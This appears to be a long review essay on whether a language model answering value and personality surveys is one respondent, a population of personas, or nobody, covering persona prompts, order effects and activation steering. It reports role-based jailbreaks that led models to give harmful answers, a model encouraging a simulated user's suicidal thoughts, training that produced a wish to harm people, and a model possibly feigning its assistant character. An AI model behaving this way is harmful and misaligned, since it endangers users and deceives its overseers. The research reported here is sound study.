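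Better descriptions wouldn't solve everything. Even with the invented characters, GPT-4's personality traits correlated with one another more strongly than people's do, and a standard analysis didn't fully recover the five traits the questionnaire measures. The demographic personas also leaned towards agreeable, conscientious and calm answers. They missed the real participants' scores by about 0.6 points on average, and by more for people who were disagreeable, careless or anxious. Petrov and colleagues suspect that training for a congenial manner is partly responsible. In the mixture, the default assistant would then influence every persona's answers, whatever the description says.

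### Simulated experiments

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tried to repeat four classic findings with simulated participants. One was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject unfair offers, even though accepting would earn them more. The researchers made 10,000 pairs of players by combining "Mr." or "Ms." with surnames from five racial groups, and gave every pair all eleven possible offers. The largest of five older OpenAI models nearly always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted offers of $1 or nothing, much as people do. The smallest model accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer.

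Each offer went to the model in its own prompt, so only the names connected one decision to the next. Yet pairs that were more likely to accept $2 were also more likely to accept $3, and the correlations between offers from $1 to $4 were above 0.9. Aher and colleagues see this as support for using names to simulate different individuals. It shows that a name can carry a persona from one prompt to another, but perhaps only a very thin one. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man only 20% of the time. A gap that wide between titles would produce strong correlations even if the surnames made no difference, in which case the 10,000 pairs might amount to a handful of types.

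The largest model's judgments of garden-path sentences, which are grammatical but mislead the reader at first, also resembled people's. In a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 75 of 100 participants continued to the last electric shock, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. Since the models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of these studies, Aher and colleagues also wrote new sentences and a new obedience scenario.

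The fourth finding is the wisdom of crowds. When many people guess a quantity, their errors largely cancel, and the median guess is often better than most of the individual ones. Aher and colleagues asked ten general-knowledge questions. With the more heavily trained models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, and for questions from an earlier human study the middle half of the answers didn't vary at all. Nearly all of them gave aluminium's melting point as 660°C, for example. A crowd can't improve on its members' answers when those answers are already correct. Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion and think that training models to be truthful may have caused it. Changing the participants' names didn't change what they knew, and the models would presumably have given the same answers with no names at all.

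Newer tests of simulated samples also give mixed results. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a simulation of the European Social Survey in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 without a country label and 0.52 with one. A label can move a model's answers in the right direction, but a correlation of 0.52 leaves nearly three quarters of the variation between countries unexplained. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of producing samples with GPT-5.4, and both diverged meaningfully from the human samples. A common complaint is that the simulated people vary too little. Researchers therefore can't assume that the characters a model plays together represent a real population, although these results don't refute the claim that models play characters.

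### Life stories for base models

Kang replies that most of these failures come from using the wrong kind of model. Post-training rewards an assistant for being clear and helpful, which suppresses much of the vagueness and variety of real people. If such a model is told to role-play a nurse from Ohio, it answers like an assistant imitating a nurse. A base model keeps what Kang calls a "mixture of voices", learned from text by hundreds of millions of people, and researchers must get it to answer consistently in one of them.

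Kang's method starts by giving a base model an open-ended prompt, such as "Tell me about yourself", and saving the life story it writes. A story may mention the narrator's hometown and debts, and its style suggests much more about the narrator. The prompt doesn't specify the narrator's demographics, so Kang estimates the probability of each trait. To match a story to a real survey participant, he multiplies the probabilities that the narrator shares each of her traits. If these are 0.9 for her gender, 0.5 for her age group and 0.6 for her level of education, the match scores 0.27. He then either assigns stories to participants so that the total score is as high as possible or gives each participant the story that scores highest for her. He puts the chosen story before the survey questions.

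With these stories, base models came closer to the distribution of answers in Pew Research Center surveys than with earlier kinds of persona prompt, and their answers were more consistent. Kang also lengthened the stories through simulated interviews, using a second, post-trained model to reject incoherent ones. Personas made this way reproduced some of the mistaken beliefs that American partisans hold about each other, such as exaggerated ideas of how the other side sees them.

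An older result supports his diagnosis. Kovač and colleagues told 16 models which values to favour and scored how far those values rose above the rest, with 0 meaning no effect. On the PVQ, Meta's base model LLaMA-65B never scored above 0.09, while a version fine-tuned to follow instructions reached 0.52. To adopt a persona, a base model needs a text that such a person might have written, because instructions have little effect on it.

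A life story may work because somewhere in its two pages the narrator reveals what matters to her, rather than because it is long. Rozen and colleagues got their best results from a single phrase, because it said what the person cared about, whereas a longer list of demographic facts often did worse. The steadiness also depends on the story staying in the prompt, so what persists between questions is a particular text read by a particular model. A researcher with 500 such stories can reasonably claim to have 500 simulated respondents. Someone who gives a chatbot the PVQ without a story has not sampled that population, and Kang's defence of base models gives no reason to think otherwise.

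## The case that a model is neither

A researcher who gives a chatbot the PVQ without a life story still gets 40 ratings, and on the third view they may be nobody's. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin comes close to this view in a review for the 2027 volume of the *Annual Review of Psychology*. According to Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a model is neither a participant whose repeated answers a researcher can simply average nor a population of people who vary independently of one another. His reasons are spread over several parts of the review, but together they amount to this argument:

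1. A researcher can average repeated answers into one individual's score only if they vary around something that stays the same when irrelevant features of the question change.
2. A model's answers change a great deal with irrelevant features, such as punctuation and the labels on the options.
3. A researcher can generalise from a set of answers to a population only if they come from individuals who vary independently.
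4. A model's answers all come from the same parameters and the same training.
5. So neither the statistics built for individuals nor those built for populations apply to a model automatically.

Lin supports the second premise with an experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas. Relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences that an earlier study had found in GPT models. Turning the instruction to answer in one word into a question also changed the models' judgments. Other models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

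Someone who thinks a model is one respondent will deny the second premise or say that the changes are small enough to average out. A defender of the population view will accept the fourth premise but deny that it rules out independent variation. The same weights produced a simulated Sanders and a simulated Trump, so if a researcher samples persona descriptions independently, the simulated people might vary independently too. Lin's best evidence against this is the wisdom-of-crowds experiment, which he takes to show that all the simulated participants draw on one shared body of knowledge.

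Lin's conclusion is weaker than the claim that nobody is answering, since a researcher could still justify one set of statistics or the other for a particular study. The stronger claim needs another premise, which Lin takes from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and his colleagues. They hold that a test measures an attribute only if the test-taker has it and differences in it cause differences in the score. A model can agree that it worries about the future, but human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and a body that can come to harm, and Lin thinks nobody has shown that a language model has either. Ye and colleagues avoid this objection by using "value" to mean only the pattern in the output. Lin himself allows that a model may have something like values. One method he cites infers them from free text instead of ratings, and it largely reproduced Schwartz's circle, so the problem may be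 the questionnaire.

### Census questions

The second premise is about degree, because people's answers also shift a little with the order of the options. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tried to measure how much of a model's answer remains once the effects of format are removed. They gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, an annual US Census Bureau survey that covers topics such as sex, health insurance, education and income. For each question, they recorded the probability a model gave to each answer letter and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million Americans.

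They measured the spread of the answers by normalised entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i and k is the number of options. H is 1 if every answer is equally likely and 0 if one answer is certain. Among Americans it is close to 1 for sex and much lower for whether the person has given birth in the past year, since most people say no. A given base model had roughly the same entropy on both questions. Larger models had higher entropy whatever the question, and every model was biased for or against the option labelled A, with the smaller ones often choosing little else.

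Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then adjusted for order by presenting each question with its answers in every possible order and averaging the probability of each answer. They limited the number of orders for the longest questions and for OpenAI's models. Suppose a model gives option A a 70% probability, whatever A stands for. It says "yes" 70% of the time when "yes" comes first and 30% of the time when "no" does, so the average is 50%. If it also leaned towards "no", those figures might be 40% and 10%, and the average of 25% would show the preference. For base models of every size, the adjusted entropy was about 1 on every question.

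Choosing among the options with equal probability would have given the same adjusted answers, which leaves little for either a single respondent or a population to explain. A person who hasn't given birth says so wherever "no" appears in the list of options. A population can be evenly divided on a question, but this one would have to be evenly divided on all 25, including the one about giving birth, and its members' answers shouldn't change when the options are reordered.

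The inference is less secure for the smallest models. If a model always answers A, averaging over the answer orders gives a uniform result even if the model would show a clear preference in some other format. A defender of the population view can also object that the prompt described nobody, since it was only a question followed by "Answer:". Kang's base models gave more humanlike answers once they had a life story to continue. But even without a story, a mixture of the people who wrote the training text should mostly deny having given birth in the past year. The defender would have to say that the prompt resembled an exam paper, in which any letter may be correct, and that the model continued it as one. This is plausible, but the defender would then be conceding that no simulated person was answering under this prompt.

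The entropy of post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, so the content did affect them. Their answers were still closer to uniform than to those of the United States or any single state. GPT-4's answers came closest to the population's, but they were nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions. This is a serious problem for the view that an unprompted model represents Americans in their true proportions. It hardly affects the one-respondent view, because no single American's answers look like the census either. A chatbot also has no sex or income to report, so these questions are a poor test of whether it has settled values.

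The researchers also examined opinion surveys, where a model might have opinions to report. They found that models seemed most aligned with whichever groups gave the most evenly spread answers. Santurkar and colleagues had reported in 2023 that base models best matched lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. In the surveys they used, those groups' answers are the closest to uniform within their categories, so a model that favoured no opinion would seem to share their views. Three of the larger chat models, two of them versions of Llama 3, didn't fit this pattern before the adjustment for order.

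### Errors that belong to no group

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025), Boelaert and colleagues find that models' answers are strongly biased and vary little on any one topic, but that the bias changes unpredictably between topics. They call this pattern "machine bias" to distinguish it from the bias of a group that is over-represented in the training data, and they reject the idea that a model has absorbed the outlook of some social group. If it had, its answers should be wrong about the wider public in a recognisable way. A model with the views of young urban graduates, for example, would be too liberal on one topic after another.

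Low variance within a topic counts against a population, whose members ought to disagree. The changing direction of the bias counts against a respondent with a typical place in society, but not against a single respondent with an odd collection of opinions, who would also be expected to show low variance. Machine bias is also hard to reconcile with the census results, because a model can't answer the same question both almost uniformly and with little variance. Averaging over orders can turn a confident answer that depends on the order into a uniform one, so the choice of method could explain some of the difference. Even so, the two findings don't support a single description of how models fail.

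A model's agreement with people's average answers can also be misleading. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) uses the World Values Survey in three languages and five countries to check whether a model's answers to different questions are related in the way that people's are. Models that match people's average answers well can still fail this check. For example, a model could match the averages on religion and abortion without reproducing the connection between the two that real respondents show.

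Answers should also change when the meaning of a question does. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). They took 30 moral scenarios on which models had agreed closely with people and changed the meaning by altering a few words or a single letter. People gave an average rating of −2.9 to someone who "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". When "shame" became "shave", their rating rose to +0.5, while GPT-4's went from −3.9 to −3.8. When a person closed the lift door on an elderly mosquito instead of an elderly neighbour, people's ratings rose from −2.4 to +1.2 and GPT-4's from −3.5 to −3.3.

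Schröder and colleagues argue that we should expect models to generalise to similar strings of words, but not necessarily to similar meanings. This is harder to dismiss as noise than sensitivity to order, because averaging over formats wouldn't remove it. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and its failure was in reading the item, and a person who misreads one item in a questionnaire is still a respondent.

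### One agent, several or a random one

Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma (2024), in *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?*, tested directly whether GPT-3 behaved as one agent, several or a random one. They gave it a ten-item personality questionnaire in ten languages at temperature 0.7, with all the items in one prompt. GPT-3 gave no usable answers in Russian. In the other nine languages there were 695 completed questionnaires, from 239 in English to 24 in Catalan.

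The questionnaire has two items for each of five traits, worded in opposite directions, such as "extraverted, enthusiastic" and "reserved, quiet". Romero and colleagues reasoned that a consistent profile in every language would mean a single personality, that separate clusters of scores within one language would suggest several personalities, and that arbitrary answers would mean a different person behind each answer.

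GPT-3's scores differed by language, most of all on agreeableness, where it averaged 6.1 out of 7 in English and about 3.2 in Spanish. After reversing one item in each pair, the researchers expected the two ratings to be almost equal, but the ratings differed by 1.58 points on average. Picking every rating at random from the seven options would give an expected difference of about 2.3, so GPT-3's answers weren't completely random. The 1.58-point average could come from one inconsistent respondent or from several consistent ones.

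Romero and colleagues looked for clusters by fitting one, two or three overlapping normal curves to the scores for each trait in each language. They compared the fits using a criterion that penalises extra curves. By this criterion, two curves fitted best in 27 of the 45 sets of scores, three in 9 and one in 9. They conclude that GPT-3 has several "non-integrated sub-personalities".

The method can't support such a strong claim. A trait score is the average of two ratings, so it has only 13 possible values, and smooth curves fit such data badly. The researchers acknowledge that some of the statistical models failed to converge. The results table also counts the highest scores on the criterion, although its caption says that the lowest is best. Even if the clusters are real, they may not be sub-personalities, because the researchers looked for them one trait at a time. A sub-personality would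 have to be a set of questionnaires that differ from the rest on several traits together, like the striver who rates success high and helping low. Two clusters on neuroticism and three on extraversion may be unrelated.

The study shows that GPT-3 lacked a single profile across languages, but not what it had instead. The newer models that Shao and colleagues tested kept recognisable profiles in English and Chinese, which suggests that the finding about GPT-3's lack of a single profile is out of date.

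### Noise around a real profile

Survey researchers already shuffle answer options because order affects people's answers too, so order effects alone don't show that there is no respondent. If order effects in models are only noise, they should be strongest where a model has no clear preference, and a profile should remain after averaging across option orders. The base models in the census study had no such profile after averaging, but recent results for other models are better.

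*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how readily models give in to users, includes a check on option order in six chat models. It compared 33 answers to each question, 21 with the options in one order and 12 with the order reversed. In 82.7% of question-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same. Listing an option first made it only about two percentage points more likely to be chosen, except in GPT-5-mini, which showed order effects of up to 23 points on yes/no questions. The questions weren't a value survey, but a model that gives the same answer all 33 times, across both orders, isn't choosing by position.

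The errors also tend to occur where we would expect them if they were noise. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) first had a model judge each option alone, so that order could play no part, and then shuffled the full list. The order mostly decided between options the model already ranked near the top. With confidence below 0.8, the model changed its choice more than a third of the time, compared with 7% of the time at 0.999 or above. This resembles GPT-4o's choice between $3,000 and a car, where order mattered only because the two were close in value. But near-ties can't explain all of the changes, because 7% is a lot for a model that is supposedly almost certain.

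The order of the answer options still affects small models' answers. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports systematic order effects in every model it tested on a set of American opinion questions, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answers of Phi-3-mini, another small model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to a whole point on the PVQ's six-point scale. The shift appeared both when the researchers prompted the model with personas and when they fine-tuned it to represent particular groups, so they attribute it to the underlying model. If they are right, giving such a model a persona doesn't remove its tendency to answer by position.

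The stable part of a model's profile may itself be an effect of format, which would be more of a problem for the one-respondent view. *GYROval* reviews research on option order and concludes that each model has its own preference for certain labels, which shifts its scores by a constant amount. Shao and colleagues' classifiers could recognise a model by habits like this even if it had no consistent values. Shuffling the options cancels the effect of a preference for a letter, but not the effect of a tendency to agree with whatever the item describes.

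*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) separates the tendency to agree from traits by using items worded in opposite directions. An anxious person agrees that she worries a lot and disagrees that she is usually relaxed. Across a group of people, average agreement with the first kind of item should therefore fall as agreement with the second kind rises. If models differ mainly in how readily they agree, the two will rise together. The researchers asked each item in a fresh context and concluded that the apparent profiles are mostly artifacts. The PVQ has no reverse-worded portraits, so it can't provide the same check, although centring removes a uniform tendency to rate everything high.

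The best support for the noise reply may come from measuring something other than the ratings. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated personality from the activity inside three models and compared the results with questionnaire scores. Rewording the prompts changed the questionnaire scores markedly, while the internal measure stayed much steadier, as one would expect if unreliable answers concealed a stable profile. But Lin points out that a clinical thermometer in boiling water also gives a steady reading, because it has reached the top of its scale. The internal measure's steadiness could count as evidence of a respondent only if the measure also predicted what a model does in ordinary conversations.

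## Whether the trained assistant stays the same respondent across contexts

The same weights can play many characters, so the case for treating a model as one respondent depends on whether the default assistant keeps the same priorities across contexts. If its priorities change with the conversation, a value score describes the assistant only in conversations like the one the researcher used.

### What could count as the same respondent

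Philosophers face a similar problem in identifying what a chatbot user is talking to. David Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the user is talking to a quasi-agent, something that behaves as though it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it does. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the candidates Chalmers considers and add two of their own.

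The simplest candidate is the model itself, defined by its weights. Chalmers rejects it because a model is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and one chip can serve many users at once. Another candidate is what Chalmers calls a virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. But because a company can also switch models partway through a conversation, he settles on the thread, the series of successive virtual instances in the same conversation.

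Survey researchers usually name a released version, such as GPT-5.4, as their respondent. But two people can use the same version with different system prompts, the instructions that a company or developer places before the user's first message. A version together with its system prompt is therefore a narrower candidate for the respondent.

The respondent could also be a character that the model plays. On Beckmann and Butlin's model-persona view, the assistant is one individual across all the conversations in which a model plays it, while on their instance-persona view, each conversation has its own assistant. They consider these two views and the virtual instance the strongest candidates.

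Suppose a researcher gives a model the PVQ 100 times in fresh contexts, half of them with no persona and half as Gandalf. She has surveyed one respondent if the weights are the respondent, two if a character can span conversations, and 100 if each thread is separate. The thread view also implies, oddly, that when researchers send each item in its own context, as is common, the 40 items go to 40 respondents and nobody completes the questionnaire. Even if Chalmers is right about what a user talks to in a single conversation, a survey researcher needs something that spans conversations, because she wants to predict answers in ones she hasn't seen.

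Philosophers disagree about whether anything lasts through even one conversation. Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of the computation to the next, and calls the apparent conversation partner an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores internal results for each token, which later steps use through a mechanism called attention. By their count, Llama 3 70B uses 64,000 such links to earlier tokens when it makes its prediction at the 101st token. But the stored results are fully determined by the transcript and the weights, so a company could delete and recompute them without changing the model's next-token probabilities. The links explain how a model's rating of the last survey item can depend on its processing of the first, provided both are in the same context.

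### Finding a character in the activations

If the assistant is one character across conversations, something inside the model should be similar whenever the model plays it. For every token, each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They say that a trait has a direction in this space if the points shift the same way whenever the text shows the trait.

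The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find such a direction, known as a persona vector. Starting from a description of a trait, researchers collect responses that show it and responses that don't. They average the activations in each group and subtract:

v = (mean activations with the trait) − (mean activations without it)

They can then add a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering. A positive multiple strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it.

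Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Marks, Lindsey and Olah report in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that system prompts, examples in the context and further training can all strengthen or weaken a trait through the same vector. A persona vector can therefore show that a trait is active, but not whether the trait belongs to the assistant or to a role someone requested.

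Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the same subtraction to whole characters. They used three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of another model, they created 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role, and an automated judge removed responses that didn't play the part. The models also answered the questions as the default assistant. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the default assistant and named the result the assistant axis.

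The researchers checked whether the axis was important, since subtracting one average from another always produces some direction. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points differs most, to the roles alone. In all three models, the main direction was similar to the assistant axis. It ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay very close to the consultants' end, but towards the middle of the range on the other leading dimensions.

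The assistant therefore has a distinct position in a space it shares with every other role. When Lu and colleagues ran the same texts through Gemma's base model, they found nearly identical dimensions, so post-training seems to have placed the assistant in a space that already existed. Both findings fit a population of simulated respondents from which training has selected one.

### What moving along the axis changes

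Lu and colleagues next steered the models along the axis. They gave each model a job close to the assistant's usual work, such as debugging software, and asked it questions like "What is your name?" Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. With some steering away from the assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With more steering, it wrote about praying to the god of the code. Gemma seldom claimed to be human and more often invented a nonhuman identity.

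Steering the models towards the assistant made it harder to jailbreak them, that is, to get them to break their rules. The jailbreaks told the models to be someone, such as a violent eco-extremist, who would help with a harmful request. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to the jailbreaks 65 to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% when they received the request alone.

The jailbreaks weaken the comparison to a human actor that defenders of the one-respondent view use to explain role-play. An actor playing a poisoner doesn't give the audience a working recipe for poison, because her own values still limit what she does on stage. In these three models, the assistant's refusals mostly disappeared once a prompt assigned the right role. A defender could reply that the assistant was badly trained, and that a better one would still refuse while playing a role.

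A model's position on the axis measures how far it has moved from the assistant, but not which values it has moved towards. Lu and colleagues had models play a role for one turn and then sent them a harmful request. The farther the first response was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Two conversations could therefore have the same position on the axis and opposite scores for benevolence.

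### Which conversations drift

A model can leave the assistant's usual position without being asked to play a role. Lu and colleagues had other models play users with invented backgrounds, and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, giving the tested models no system prompt. The tested models stayed within the assistant's range when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it when users talked through emotional troubles or pressed them on whether AI is self-aware. All three tested models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

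In one conversation, Llama 3.3 encouraged the suicidal thoughts of a simulated user in distress. Lu and colleagues could prevent this by limiting how far the activations moved from the assistant. At each step, their method measures the position along the axis and, if it is below a chosen minimum, raises it to that minimum. For Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ability tests. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character.

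A model that drifts may still be the same respondent, since people also behave differently from one occasion to the next. Lu and colleagues didn't give the models a value questionnaire, so some of the drift may be in the models' manner rather than their values. But when an assistant trained to be helpful and harmless encourages suicide, more than its manner has clearly changed.

A questionnaire might also miss the drift. Lu and colleagues could predict 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position from the user's latest message alone, but only about 10% of the change since the model's previous response. They conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before. Practical requests with a clear end point kept the models close to the assistant, and a PVQ item requires only a number from 1 to 6. An item sent after a long, emotional conversation could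 therefore return the model to the assistant just before it answers, and the score would look stable even if the model had drifted during the conversation.

The experiment can't establish this, because messages in a conversation about grief tend to resemble one another, so the latest message also carries information about the earlier ones. The PVQ's wording could also have the opposite effect, since "How much like you is this person?" invites the model to reflect on itself, and demands for self-reflection were among the messages that caused drift. A researcher could test both possibilities by recording the model's activations while it answers the items.

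### Anthropic's persona-selection hypothesis

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, suggest why training one character would leave the others so easy to reach. According to their persona selection model, which combines the population and the single respondent, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic presents this as a theory that might explain why its models behave in human-like ways, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete it is. They cite the assistant axis as evidence, but it isn't independent support because Lindsey worked on both projects.

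Some of the best evidence for the persona-selection account comes from training with surprisingly broad effects. For example, models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. On this account, the training made characters who would write such code more probable, and some of those characters are malicious. When the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, the broad effect disappeared, as the account predicts, because writing bad code on request doesn't suggest malice.

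These results suggest that a model's answers are organised by character, so that when one answer changes, related answers change too. A value questionnaire needs this coherence. The results also suggest that further training can replace the character, so one released version's profile may not hold for the next.

The account allows for a selected character that is not fully definite. On a strict version that Marks and colleagues discuss, post-training works like evidence about who the Assistant is, making some possible characters more likely and others less. Because evidence rarely leaves only one possibility, the default assistant could be a mixture of similar characters. Treating it as one respondent would then be a good approximation wherever those characters agree.

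Marks and colleagues also found signs of the assistant's preferences outside its own turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user says he will flip a coin to choose the assistant's task. The task is an easy probability problem if the coin lands heads and writing a program to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model, continuing in the user's voice, wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model favoured whichever result led to a task that Claude prefers, while its base model was usually close to even.

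The result fits better with the view that the preferences belong to the trained model as a whole than with the view that they belong only to a character and appear only when that character speaks. But the assistant doesn't appear in every context. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it produced what looks like part of a computer file instead of a poem.

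Marks and colleagues discuss two extreme interpretations of how the model relates to the Assistant character. The model may have goals of its own and only pretend to be the Assistant, or it may be neutral and run the character as an operating system runs a program. If the model were pretending, a questionnaire would record the values of the character it was playing. Marks and colleagues don't think the existing evidence is enough to choose between these interpretations.

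### Fifty models answer neutrally and as a human

If the assistant is a distinct respondent, a model should answer differently when it isn't told to simulate a person. Plisiecki and colleagues gave their 50 models the same items under three prompts. The neutral prompt didn't say who was answering. The human-simulation prompt asked for an average human's answer and told the model not to answer as an AI. The third prompt told the model to answer as itself, using whatever in its functioning best corresponded to the human experience in the item.

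For each of 1,312 items, they compared how much the models disagreed:

πᵢ = (variance among models, neutral prompt) / (variance among models, human simulation)

A ratio above 1 means the models disagreed more under the neutral prompt. The ratio was 18 for an item about being curious and nearly 16 for "I seek out pleasure in life", from a Schwartz values questionnaire. Across the 1,310 items comparable under all three prompts, the typical variance was 0.87 under the neutral prompt and about 61% lower, at 0.34, under human simulation. The typical variance was 1.04 when the models answered as themselves.

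Answers varied much more between models under a neutral prompt than under an explicit request to answer as an ordinary person. If the neutral prompt had simply led each model to answer as an ordinary person from its training text, the variation should have been about the same in both cases. The neutral answers must therefore also reflect something else that differs between models. Post-training is a likely source, and a character produced by post-training would be a respondent distinct from the people a model can simulate.

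The human prompt could have reduced disagreement between models simply because it asked them all to simulate an average human. People asked to guess the average height of an adult would also give similar answers, however different their own heights. A fairer test would have every model simulate the same varied set of individuals, then compare the models' disagreement about each individual with their disagreement under the neutral prompt.

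Random sampling might also explain why the variance was higher under neutral prompts than under human simulation, since the models mostly answered each item once at temperature 1. Three items appeared twice with identical neutral prompts, and the models' two answers had a correlation of 0.55. If that held for all the items, stable differences between models would account for about 0.48 of the neutral variance of 0.87. That is still more than the entire variance under human simulation, so randomness probably doesn't explain the gap, although the estimate is based on only three items.

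Some models may also have treated the neutral question as addressed to an AI and others as addressed to a person. Telling the models to answer as themselves should have removed that confusion, but disagreement rose. The instruction may have introduced another confusion, because it isn't obvious what seeking pleasure would mean for a language model.

The models' disagreements may have little to do with their priorities. A single dimension accounted for 47% of the differences between models' questionnaire scores under the neutral prompt. Plisiecki and colleagues interpret it partly as readiness to claim inner experiences and partly as a tendency to give socially approved answers. A model that denies seeking pleasure could give the same rating whether it ranks pleasure low or denies being able to feel any. Even GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro were far apart on this dimension.

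The study by Plisiecki and colleagues gives moderate support to the idea that models have a default respondent distinct from a typical human, but less support to the idea that this respondent stays the same across prompts. They scored each model on the items where simulating a human reduced disagreement, then compared how the models ranked under the neutral prompt with how they ranked when answering as themselves. The rank correlation was only 0.48. Both prompts should elicit the default assistant, if there is one, so the rankings should have matched more closely if it were a consistent respondent.

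### What each position predicts

The three positions lead to different expectations about role-play, unrelated topics and long conversations:

| Context | One respondent | Population | No respondent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested role-play | Scores change during the role and return afterwards | Each role has its own coherent priorities | Scores change without forming coherent priorities | Questionnaires on older models; Plisiecki and colleagues on newer ones, for an average human only |
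| Unrelated topics | The order of priorities mostly stays the same | The order changes when a topic suggests a different speaker | Scores change as erratically as they do with the format | PVQ on older models; activations in three open models |
| Long conversations | Scores vary around one profile | Scores settle within a conversation and diverge between conversations | Scores follow the latest text and never settle | Lu and colleagues, activations only, up to 15 turns |

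Researchers have tested role-play the most, but it does the least to distinguish the one-respondent view from the population view, because both allow a model playing Gandalf to score differently from the assistant. The two views differ on whether the assistant's values limit the role while it lasts, and on what happens once it ends. The jailbreaks are evidence against such limits in three models from 2024 and 2025. Plisiecki and colleagues tested models as recent as Claude Opus 4.7, but they sent every item in a fresh context, so their results don't show whether a model returns to its default after a role.

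Unrelated topics make a better test. GPT-3.5's priorities changed after chats about jokes and grammar, which is hard to reconcile with a persistent assistant. The three models that Lu and colleagues studied stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing but not in conversations about grief or machine consciousness. For those models, the evidence suggests that the respondent persists across everyday tasks but becomes unreliable in more personal conversations. Measuring activations along one axis can't establish whether the models' values follow the same pattern.

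On the population view, if each exchange rules out some of the possible characters, two conversations that begin alike should grow further apart as they get longer, while answers within each become more consistent. On the one-respondent view, any shift in answers caused by talking about grief should fade once the user returns to ordinary work. A researcher could test this by asking the same PVQ items after 5, 15 and 50 turns, with a return to an ordinary task before some of the questionnaires. If the scores moved back toward their earlier levels after the return, the drift would look more like a mood than a new respondent.

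## What an average of a model's answers estimates

Researchers who give a model a value survey usually publish an average, and its meaning depends on what they averaged over. In statistics, an estimand is the quantity a researcher wants to estimate. A statement like "the model scores 4.4 on achievement" could refer to at least four estimands, and the same model can have a different value for each.

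Suppose a researcher gives a model the PVQ item about success, which has a six-point scale. The default assistant's answers average 5 when she requests no persona. She then has the model answer as four personas, whose answers average 2, 3, 5 and 6.

### Four averages from one model

She can average over repeated runs of one prompt, which estimates

μ(c) = Σₐ a × P(a | c)

where P(a | c) is the probability of answer a in context c. For the prompt without a persona, this mean is 5. More runs only bring her closer to it, and if she can see the model's probabilities she needs no runs at all. The weights are those probabilities, so they depend slightly on temperature. The invented probabilities that illustrated temperature earlier have a mean of 3.89 at temperature 1 and 4 at temperature 0.

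All three positions agree that this mean describes the model in one context. On the one-respondent view, it describes how the assistant answers in one kind of situation. On the population view, it averages the answers of the personas the prompt leaves possible, weighted by each persona's probability. On the third view, it describes the prompt rather than anyone's values.

A researcher can also average over wordings that mean the same thing. If reversing the answer options lowers the default assistant's average from 5 to 4.6, the mean over both orders is 4.8. Averaging this way suits the one-respondent view, in which wording adds noise to an underlying score, and it suits the population view if rewording the question doesn't change who answers. Equal weights make sense for the order of the options, because the researcher can list every order and has no reason to prefer one. Nobody can list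 every paraphrase, so an average over six templates depends on who wrote them, and if two are nearly identical, the wording they share gets double weight.

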